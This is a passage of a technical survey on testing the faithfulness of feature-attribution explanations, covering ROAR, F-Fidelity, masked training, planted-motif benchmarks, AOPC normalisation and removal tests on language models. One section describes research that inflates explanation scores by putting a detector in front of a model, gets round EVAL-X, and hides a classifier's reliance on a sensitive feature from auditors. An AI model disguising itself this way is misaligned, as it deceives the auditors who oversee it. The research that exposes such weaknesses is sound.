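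This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. Blurring may still improve how a heatmap ranks the pixels, because averaging neighbouring scores can reduce noise, even though it adds no new information. The safest conclusion is that a random baseline for photographs should remove an area of the same shape, as well as the same size, as the explanation does.

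### Retraining on text, one step at a time

ROAR can also underrate a faithful attribution when the input contains repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", either "great" or "liked" is enough to identify the review as positive. If a model relies on "great", a faithful attribution may give "liked" a low score. After "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high.

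*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by recomputing the attribution after each round of retraining. Recursive ROAR replaces the top 10% of tokens with a mask token, trains a new model, computes new attributions from it, masks another 10%, and so on. The second model depends on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks that word first and the next round removes it. Hooker and colleagues had noted that some models would need this recomputation, but their experiments were too large for it.

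The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of tokens masked. Madsen and colleagues summarised it as the area between this curve and the curve for random masking, divided by the largest possible area. A method would reach that maximum if its first removals brought accuracy straight down to the level for fully masked text. A method that does worse than random selection gets a negative contribution.

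The researchers tested attention, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients on eight data sets. They used RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and an older kind of network with a single attention layer. No method was consistently the best, and a method that beat random selection on one task or model could fail to beat it on another. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, which the researchers concluded was rarely worthwhile. For predicting diabetes from long, repetitive medical records, gradients beat random masking only when the researchers recomputed the attributions.

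Recomputing the attributions makes the test even less about the original model, because every attribution after the first 10% explains a retrained model. The test can therefore be used to evaluate an attribution method over a whole data set, but not an explanation of one prediction. It also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs its own series of models.

### Training a model to handle missing words

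Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start, then explain and test that same model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they thought the usual objection to removal tests needed a better argument. If someone removes a word from a fixed model's input and the model's confidence falls, the removal undoubtedly caused the fall. Training on such inputs might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

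Their own argument was that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data. But the model's response to an input unlike any in the training data also depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation compares its output for each word with its output for a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the output for the mask token, which nothing in the training data determined.

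I think both points are right, but they apply to different questions. A removal test on an unchanged model correctly measures how that model behaves when a word is missing. It is weaker evidence of what the model learned to base its predictions on.

Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets. When they removed random tokens from test inputs, the models trained with these copies were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained without them.

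They also compared five removal methods on ordinary models. Using a mask token and stopping the model from attending to the removed positions did the least harm. Deleting the tokens or replacing their internal representations with zeros often did more. Averaging the model's predictions over words that another language model suggested for the gaps was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. After the special training, the removal methods they retested gave almost the same results.

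Fidelity scores often got worse with the new models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 percentage points. Comprehensiveness also fell, from 55.8 to 31.6, for a search that tests many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. The researchers attributed the higher scores on ordinary models to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find a selection that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

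That is probably part of the reason, but the training also gives the model practice at finding the answer from a few scattered words. It may therefore rely less on any particular word, and its lower comprehensiveness would then be genuine. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the ordinary and specially trained models differ in both respects.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further. They criticised ROAR for requiring too much computation, for leaking the correct label and for testing a retrained model instead of the model of interest. Their method leaves half of each training batch intact so that the model remains good at its normal task. In the other half, it masks random tokens at a rate that varies by text from 0% to 100%, so the model trains on texts with any amount missing.

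Random masking in training doesn't guarantee that the model has seen masks like those in the test, because an attribution might pick out an unusual combination of words. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a statistical check, which recorded the typical range of the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then calculated how unusual the values were for texts masked according to an attribution. The check can give evidence that an input is off-distribution, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is in-distribution.

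They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 data sets and compared nine ways of scoring tokens. Methods that mask tokens to score them, such as leaving out one token at a time, were generally more faithful than gradients. Masked tokens are unfamiliar to an ordinary model and distort both these scores and the faithfulness test, so the training improved both the explanations and their evaluation. Testing also now took little enough computation to search directly for the masking order with the best faithfulness score.

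The method requires training the model this way before deployment, so it does not apply to an ordinary model already in use.

### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for existing models. The test fine-tunes a copy of the model, training it a little further on inputs with random gaps. Because the gaps don't depend on any attribution, their shape can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used for every method being compared.

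The test also limits how much it removes. Let n be the number of features in the input and s the number that the explanation selects. During fine-tuning, the copy sees inputs with up to a fraction β of their features missing. The test then removes features at random from one side of the explanation or the other:

number of selected features removed = the smaller of α⁺ × s and β × n

number of unselected features removed = the smaller of α⁻ × (n − s) and β × n

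The evaluator chooses the fractions α⁺ and α⁻. Each of the two scores, which are versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, is the copy's accuracy on full inputs minus its average accuracy over many such random removals.

For example, in a picture with 1,000 patches, with β at 0.1 and both other fractions at 0.5, the first test removes a random 50 patches if the explanation selects 100. If it selects 600, the limit reduces the number removed from 300 to 100. The second test removes only 100 of the unselected patches in both cases, so it checks whether the model can do without a small part of the rest, not whether the explanation is enough by itself. The limit keeps the gaps similar to those the model was adapted to, but the score loses some of the original meaning of sufficiency.

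To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation from an established method and made six versions of it, replacing increasing proportions with noise, typically from 0% to 100%. Less noise should mean a better explanation, so the correct ranking of the versions is known. They ranked the versions with each test at 19 levels of sparsity, from 5% to 95%. The table gives the average correlation with the correct ranking when the tests removed selected features. I have reversed the paper's signs so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is exactly backwards. "Partial removal" is an earlier test, from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, that removes a random part of the explanation but doesn't fine-tune the model.

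| Data set and starting explanation | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.57 | −0.76 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.42 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

ROAR tended to rank the noisier versions of Grad-CAM higher on both data sets, as did ordinary fidelity on CIFAR-100. Partial removal did nearly as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so fine-tuning and the limit mattered mainly in the fourth. All four tests ranked the versions almost perfectly when they removed unselected features instead.

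On text, by contrast, ordinary fidelity already ranked the versions almost perfectly for an older type of network on film reviews and BoolQ, so F-Fidelity had almost nothing to improve. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how quickly a model's accuracy falls as random features are removed. If it falls slowly, ordinary fidelity is good enough.

These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, whose scores for text changed a lot after special training, because a test can inflate every explanation's score and still rank the explanations correctly. Telling a clean explanation from one that is 20% noise is also easier than comparing two good methods. The design assumes that the starting explanation is good. If it were no better than random, adding noise wouldn't make it worse, and there would be no correct ranking. In other tests with known answers, researchers avoid this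 assumption by planting the evidence themselves.

F-Fidelity can also estimate how large an explanation should be. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised model whose features fall into groups, with features in the same group equally important. Losing one feature from the top group matters more than losing any number from the groups below. The proof also assumes that the attribution ranks features by their SHAP scores and that the fine-tuned copy handles missing features perfectly up to the limit.

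Suppose the top group has 200 of the 1,000 patches, with the same settings as before. The test removes half of the selected patches, up to a limit of 100. Until the explanation selects 200 patches, every removed patch comes from the top group, and the score rises as the explanation grows. Beyond 200, the test still removes 100 patches, but some come from less important groups, so the score falls from its peak at 200, the true size of the top group.

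If the limit were 200 patches, the number removed would keep growing until the explanation selected 400, and the theorem would only place the peak between 200 and 400. Zheng and colleagues report experiments that support the theorem, but features in real photographs and texts seldom divide into such clean groups.

### Masking throughout training

In August 2026, Guide Labs, the developer of a language model called Steerling-8B, made familiarity with missing features part of the definition of faithfulness. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions:

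- Agreement: the scores predict how the output will change when someone alters the input, to within a stated error.
- Validity: the alterations belong to a "training-supported intervention family", meaning that the model's training included such inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The validity condition rules out a removal test that replaces words with zeros or random tokens if the model wasn't trained on such replacements. Without that training, even a perfect prediction of the model's response wouldn't count as faithful. The condition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's position, which asked for degrees of faithfulness and didn't require any particular training.

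Steerling-8B meets the condition for masked tokens because it is trained as a masked diffusion model. Its training hides a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning, roughly "nothing is known about this position". To score an input token, Madsen and colleagues replace it with the mask token and record the change in the model's score for the output.

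The model has eight billion parameters and scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Its design includes other constraints besides masking, so this comparison doesn't measure how much masking alone lowers the score. The model shows that developers can build this kind of test into a general language model, whereas earlier work had done so for classifiers.

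Two valid tests of faithfulness can still disagree. In the OR model, either "dull" or "boring" is enough for a negative verdict, so if a review contains both, masking one word at a time gives each a score of zero. Adding these scores wrongly predicts that masking both words will change nothing. The attribution therefore counts as faithful if the test masks only one word at a time, but not if it also masks both together.

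Most large language models learn by predicting the next token and never see masked text, so masking their inputs fails the validity condition. Without retraining them, researchers can replace the removed words with plausible text from elsewhere, so the input at least still looks like ordinary writing.

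## Tests with known answers and attempts to inflate the scores

Fidelity tests often disagree about which explanation is best, and running more of them won't show which test is right. Researchers need cases where they already know the correct explanation to judge the tests. They create these by planting the evidence in a data set or by building the model by hand.

### Planted motifs in graphs

Many artificial data sets for graph networks are made by attaching a small pattern, called a motif, to random graphs. In BA-2Motif, the label depends on whether a graph contains a "house", which is five nodes joined like a square with a triangular roof. *MotifExplainer* (2022) counts the edges inside the motif as the correct explanation and measures how accurately each method finds them. Real molecules have no known correct explanation, so the paper uses fidelity and sparsity for those.

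*Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) reports the chance that a method ranks a random motif edge above a random edge outside the motif. Guessing would score 0.5. On trees with grid-shaped motifs attached, plain gradients scored 0.667 and GNNExplainer scored 0.875. On trees with rings attached, gradients scored 0.905 and GNNExplainer scored 0.948.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) provides a generator that plants motifs in graphs and automatically records the correct explanation for each node, which is every part of a motif close enough for the network to use. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) still used this generator.

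Rathee and colleagues pointed out that a network may predict the labels from something other than the features in this kind of answer key. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises an example from Faber and colleagues. Suppose graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B. A network can output class 0 by default and switch to class 1 when it finds motif B. It never uses motif A, so a faithful explanation of class 0 would leave motif A out and be marked wrong under the answer key.

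The planted motif can also be larger than necessary. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle inside it. An explanation that highlights only the triangle may therefore be better, although it misses part of the planted answer. The paper suggests searching for the smallest motif that determines the trained network's prediction. This would help, but the search has to run the network on pieces of graphs, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

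High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network learned the planted rule either. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a network that classified 99.64% of its graphs correctly. A motif called House-X defined one of the classes, but the network was also very likely to assign eight other motifs to that class. The network had apparently learned a looser rule that these motifs also fitted.

Fidelity scores can be poor for a planted motif even when the network uses it. For molecules that may cause mutations, the accepted explanation is a nitro group with only two bonds. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* points out that this is far smaller than any molecule in the training data. The network may therefore misclassify the nitro group when it appears alone, which gives the correct explanation a poor Fidelity-. The paper reports that its partial-removal scores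 agree better with the accepted explanations.

### Making a model use a known feature

A planted feature is also a poor test in photographs if the model can predict the label without using it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) presented a benchmark of images and models in which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argued against this that a model trained to recognise backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if the object in the foreground also predicted the label.

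They avoided this problem by making the original labels useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a random label, positive or negative.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to all the photographs labelled positive.
3. Train a network on the altered photographs and test it on new ones.

Without the artefact, the network can't be expected to do better than 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it. The answer key covers the whole area where the artefact appears or would have appeared, because a network can also recognise a negative photograph by its lack of a watermark.

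Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur, noise, a watermark, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, a correct attribution should give nearly all of its score to the artefact's area. SHAP did best, giving that area 69% of its score on average, but the area covered an average of 40% of the image, so random scores would have given it 40%. Attributions were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. SHAP also gave less of its score to fainter watermarks, which people are most likely to miss without help.

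A similar experiment on 12,000 beer reviews gave a clearer result. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could only have done by using these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs.

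Zhou and colleagues also tried models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models found the articles almost perfectly. The researchers then made only half of each review's articles depend on the label and replaced the others with random articles. The models sometimes selected the random articles and missed meaningful ones, so a reader would have concluded that both halves mattered.

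These experiments compare attributions directly with the known answer. They don't show whether a removal test would have given the better attributions a higher score.

### A network built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison in *AttributionLab*. They set a network's weights themselves, because planting features in the data did not guarantee that a trained network would use them. One of their trained networks reached 100% accuracy by using the planted objects at the edge of each image while ignoring those in the centre, which were half of the evidence.

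Their network identifies the most common colour among coloured patches on a plain background. It detects and counts the pixels of each colour on its list, then turns the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability and pixels of the other listed colours lower it, so the correct attribution for every pixel is known.

The network has two versions. One ignores colours that are not on its list. In the other, unlisted colours activate extra units randomly connected to the counting stage, which makes the output erratic. This imitates how a trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

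Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct answer, then ranked them again with insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a group of pixels match the change in output when those pixels are removed. The table gives the correlation between each measure's ranking and the correct one.

| Measure | Network erratic on unlisted colours | Network ignores unlisted colours |
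|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is unusually direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort removal tests, because the two networks differ only in their response to such inputs. Insertion was worthless on the erratic network, and its correlation was modest even on the other one, perhaps partly because several methods' insertion curves overlapped there, so their order meant little. The exact correlations may not carry over to trained classifiers, which are much more complex than a counting network.

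The hand-built network also shows how much an attribution can depend on its settings. Integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test when it started from a black image, the usual choice, but passed when it started from the true background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the probability with those that lowered it.

Even in a linear model, the right answer depends on which output is being explained. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained such a model to recognise handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution to a class's score is its weight times its brightness. They then changed the weights so that the top-left corner pixel had the largest contribution for every digit. This raised all ten scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanations scored 100%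 before the change and 0% after it on the "pointing game", which checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies in a box drawn around the object.

The new explanations were correct about the scores, so the pointing game had measured plausibility rather than fidelity. But the corner pixel did not affect which digit the model chose, so an explanation of why it chose a seven instead of a one should leave that pixel out.

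### Whether removal scores agree with each other

Most researchers have neither a planted answer nor a hand-built network. They can still check whether removal scores are consistent, since scores that contradict each other can't all be right.

Wang and Wang found that on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, masking random pixels at first lowered the class's score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The top pixels of the best-performing attribution methods were also scattered, whereas Grad-CAM's were close together. To separate the effect of location from that of scatter, Wang and Wang masked a random selection from a large set of Grad-CAM's top pixels. This lowered the score more than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order or fully at random, so both location and scatter matter.

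Song and colleagues had found the opposite in retrained networks, where compact gaps did more harm than scattered ones. An ordinary network has not been trained to fill in scattered gaps, so an explanation's shape can raise its score on one test and lower it on the other.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined consistency in more detail. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its output for all 10,000 test images with four methods: gradient size, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation). They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network. They calculated AOPC by removing up to 100 pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. A good explanation should produce a large fall in the output when the highest-scoring pixels go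 first and a small fall when the lowest-scoring do. They replaced the removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

Changing the removal order almost reversed the ranking. With highest-first removal, gradient times input ranked first when the filler was the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first when the filler was random. With lowest-first removal, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition were best and gradient times input was last. An edge detector can't explain a network, so its success means the test is flawed. Tomsett and colleagues think it did well because it gives its lowest scores to large patches of even colour, and painting over these removes little information.

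They also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order for each image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the results without the edge detector:

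| Score | Average-colour filler | Random-colour filler |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-scoring first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-scoring first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of changing it alone | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest alpha to 0.48, because its rank was similar for most images. The low alphas mean that the method with the best average may well not give the best explanation of a particular image, which matters to someone relying on a single prediction. The overall ranking is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the averages over 10,000 images were very precise.

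Finally, Tomsett and colleagues compared the scores with one another, image by image. A faithful explanation should have a high AOPC when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a low AOPC when the lowest-ranked are removed first, so the two scores should correlate negatively if both measure fidelity. The correlation was positive for all five methods, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A likely reason is that the network's output for some images falls whichever pixels are removed, so both scores partly measure this fragility instead of the explanation's quality.

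Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network, so they present this as proof only that such scores can be unreliable. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "no single metric should be treated as authoritative", and recommend reporting where several measures disagree.

### Why AOPC values from different models are not comparable

AOPC also depends on how the model combines its features. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with small models of four on-or-off features, all switched on. They remove the features one at a time until none is left and average the four falls in output. Trying every possible order gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any attribution could achieve:

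| Model's output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (a OR b) + 0.3 (c OR d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (a AND b) + 0.3 (c AND d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the first model, the correct order of removal is d, b, a, c. The output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The correct order for the second model scores 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one feature. An AOPC of 0.65 is the worst possible result for the AND model and impossible for the OR model.

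Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the model's own limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible)/(highest possible − lowest possible)

Both perfect attributions then score 1. The correction applies to comprehensiveness, where the highest-scoring words are removed first, and to their version of sufficiency, where the lowest-scoring words are removed first and a low value is good.

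Real language models differed just as much. On the same set of short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be excellent for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

They then ranked models and attribution methods with and without the correction, using twelve models, eight methods and five data sets. They measured how much the order changed with Kendall's coefficient, another measure of correlation between rankings. For attribution methods on the longer texts, it was between 0.81 and 0.99. For models, it fell as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on news articles and 0.43 for sufficiency on film-review sentences. The ranking of the models didn't change in one case, sufficiency on pairs of sentences.

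Researchers can therefore usually skip the correction when they compare methods on a single model, but they need it when they compare models. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared models without it. In one of these, by Hase and colleagues, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell after the model was trained on incomplete texts. If that training lowered the highest possible score, LIME's score could have fallen without its explanations getting any worse.

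Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because even a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues' faster search builds up the order word by word and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders, it took about a minute for a 100-word text on a powerful graphics processor and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. For models trained on news articles, the search needed to keep 1,000 partial orders.

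The correction doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The search runs the model on thousands of masked texts and keeps the most extreme responses, so an erratic model could have a very high upper limit that no accurate explanation would approach. A low normalised score may then reflect the model's erratic behaviour as much as the attribution's faults.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

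Unlike anyone in the cases above, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately set out to cheat. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, they raised the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of the ERASER benchmark without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They reverse the usual sign of sufficiency, making it f(S alone) − f(x), so that higher is better for both scores. Adding comprehensiveness, f(x) − f(x without S), cancels out f(x) and leaves f(S alone) − f(x without S). Both terms are probabilities, so the sum can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model gives its prediction a probability of 1 from the highlighted words alone and 0 when they are removed. Higher confidence in the prediction for the full text also raises the limit on comprehensiveness and lowers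 the limit on sufficiency. If that confidence is 90%, comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.9 and sufficiency can't exceed 0.1.

The trick depends on the fact that a full review looks different from a handful of highlighted words or a review with gaps. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to tell these apart and put it in front of the original one:

- If the input looks like a full text, the original model classifies it as usual.
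- If it looks like the highlighted words for some label, the system gives that label a probability of 1.
- If it looks like a text whose highlighted words for some label are missing, the system gives that label a probability of 0.

Users who submit ordinary texts would notice no difference. With the top 10% of tokens as the explanation, the scores changed as follows:

| Data and attribution method | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sufficiency (higher is better), before and after |
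|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18, 0.89 | −0.11, −0.09 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | −0.08, −0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05, 0.59 | −0.01, 0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09, 0.73 | 0.08, 0.26 |

For LIME on BoolQ, the sum rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00, because the detector correctly recognised 99.8% of inputs. The comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words on film reviews also rose, from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's uninflated score of 0.38.

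With random highlighting included in the average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, while sufficiency rose by 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. Almost all of the gain in sufficiency on film reviews came from random highlighting. The paper prints identical results for random highlighting on both data sets, so one of the two may be a misprint, but the large gains in comprehensiveness don't depend on it.

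Judging explanations with a separate model didn't prevent cheating either. EVAL-X tests systems that select some words from a text and classify it from those alone. Such a system could cheat by using a code, such as selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X therefore passes the selected words to a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, which shouldn't have learned the code. Hsia and colleagues got around this by selecting the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten words per review, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model. This drop of 8.8 points was smaller than the ten points they took as a sign of cheating, even though the selection used nothing about the original model except its prediction.

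### When inflation matters

The detector trick works by changing how the model responds to incomplete texts. Comprehensiveness measures that response correctly, but the response isn't evidence of how the system processes complete texts.

The danger is therefore greatest when the same people can adjust both the model and its explanations to get a good score. Networks trained to explain themselves, such as those of Bassan and colleagues, could learn to recognise their own selections and make overconfident predictions from them, without anyone intending it. Scores on the features such a network was trained to select are weak evidence that it uses them in the same way when it is given the full input.

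An auditor who compares several attributions of a fixed model is in a better position, because the attribution methods can't change the model's response to a given masked text. A method can raise its score only by choosing different words. But the auditor has to be sure that the model isn't disguised. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work in which Slack and colleagues designed a similar disguise to hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. A company that expects an audit could disguise its model in the same way.

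One can also optimise explanations for a score without changing the model. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take a weighted average of several attributions and choose the weights that minimise infidelity for the prediction in question. They prove that the combination's infidelity is never higher than the same weighted average of the individual infidelities. This is a legitimate way to improve an explanation if infidelity, with the chosen perturbations, measures what the user wants to know.

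But improving one measure can make another worse. On four of the five image classifiers that Decker and colleagues tested, the combination of attributions optimised for low infidelity was less stable under small changes to the input than a plain average. For VGG-16, the average change in the explanation was 0.644 for this combination, 0.596 for the plain average and 0.424 for a combination optimised for stability. A directly optimised score is therefore poor evidence of an explanation's quality in other respects, even when the model is fixed.

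## Removal tests on models that generate text

A film-review classifier gives each label a probability, so researchers running a removal test can track how that probability changes. A chatbot writes a sentence or a page of text, which may differ each time it runs. Before running a removal test on it, researchers have to choose what to score, what to remove, what to put in its place and how many runs are practical.

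Take a prompt of four sentences:

1. Ada Brandt grew up in Oslo.
2. She moved to Lisbon in 2009.
3. She opened a bakery there.
4. In which city is her bakery?

Suppose a model answers "It is in Lisbon". The probabilities in this example are invented.

### Which output to score

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the answer so far. Each step is therefore a classification that methods made for classifiers can explain. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) mostly explain the first token of the answer.

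Here the first token is "It", if each word is one token. To keep the sums short, let "is" and "in" always have a probability of one. Removing one sentence at a time might then give:

| Sentence removed | "It" | "Lisbon", after "It is in" | Whole answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0 |
| 1 (Oslo) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 | −0.05 |
| 2 (Lisbon) | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 4.50 |
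| 3 (bakery) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.41 |
| 4 (question) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 3.81 |

Only the question matters when the test scores the first token of the answer, but sentence 2 matters most when it scores "Lisbon". A first-token score works for one-word answers, but it can miss the evidence entirely when the answer opens with a stock phrase.

The last two columns use the whole answer. The researcher appends the original answer to each altered prompt and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. In practice, the researcher adds the logarithms of these probabilities, because the product becomes tiny for long answers. The sum is the answer's log-probability. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer, so chance differences between answers don't affect the score.

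*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, corrects for length by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens and converting the average back into a probability. Removing sentence 2 then lowers the bakery answer's score from 0.92 to 0.30. But averaging can hide a large effect. If only one token in a 40-token answer depends on the evidence, and its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the score falls by just 11%.

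Another weakness of a fixed answer is that each token can depend on the answer's earlier tokens as well as on the prompt. If the model had written "Lisbon, the capital of Portugal", the word "Portugal" would stay likely without sentence 2, because "Lisbon" would still be in the answer.

### What to remove and what to put in its place

Cutting the token "Lisbon" from "She moved to Lisbon in 2009" leaves "She moved to in 2009", which is ungrammatical. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) prefer to use sentences as the unit, on the grounds that a sentence expresses a complete thought and a token usually doesn't. The unit can also be a step of the model's written reasoning or, in a system that looks up documents before answering, a whole document.

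Many attribution methods score tokens, so ranking sentences requires combining the token scores. Rezaee and colleagues add up the scores in each sentence, whereas Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average them. The choice can reverse a ranking. A sentence of thirty tokens that each score 0.01 has a higher sum than a sentence of five tokens that each score 0.05 (0.30 versus 0.25), but a lower average.

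Removing the question does almost as much damage as removing sentence 2, but the question isn't evidence for "Lisbon". A test of evidence should therefore keep the question and remove only the other three sentences.

Whole sentences still depend on each other. With sentence 2 deleted, the prompt reads "Ada Brandt grew up in Oslo. She opened a bakery there." The word "there" now refers to Oslo, so the deletion has created evidence for a different answer. A filler that marks the gap might avoid this, but each filler has its own drawbacks:

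- Walker and Ewetz overwrite sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. A prompt with a row of them in the middle is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data.
- Yuan and colleagues use the padding token, whose usual job is to bring texts to equal length, when they estimate how much the image and the text each contribute.
- Whitespace looks harmless, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite studies in which small changes in spacing or punctuation altered a model's output.
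- ReAGent, an attribution method from 2024, fills gaps with words that a second language model suggests. The text stays fluent, but the new words bring in information of their own.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking any one filler. For a prompt token t, a prompt p and a fixed response r, their score is

A(t) = log [Pr(r given p) / Pr(r given p with t unknown)]

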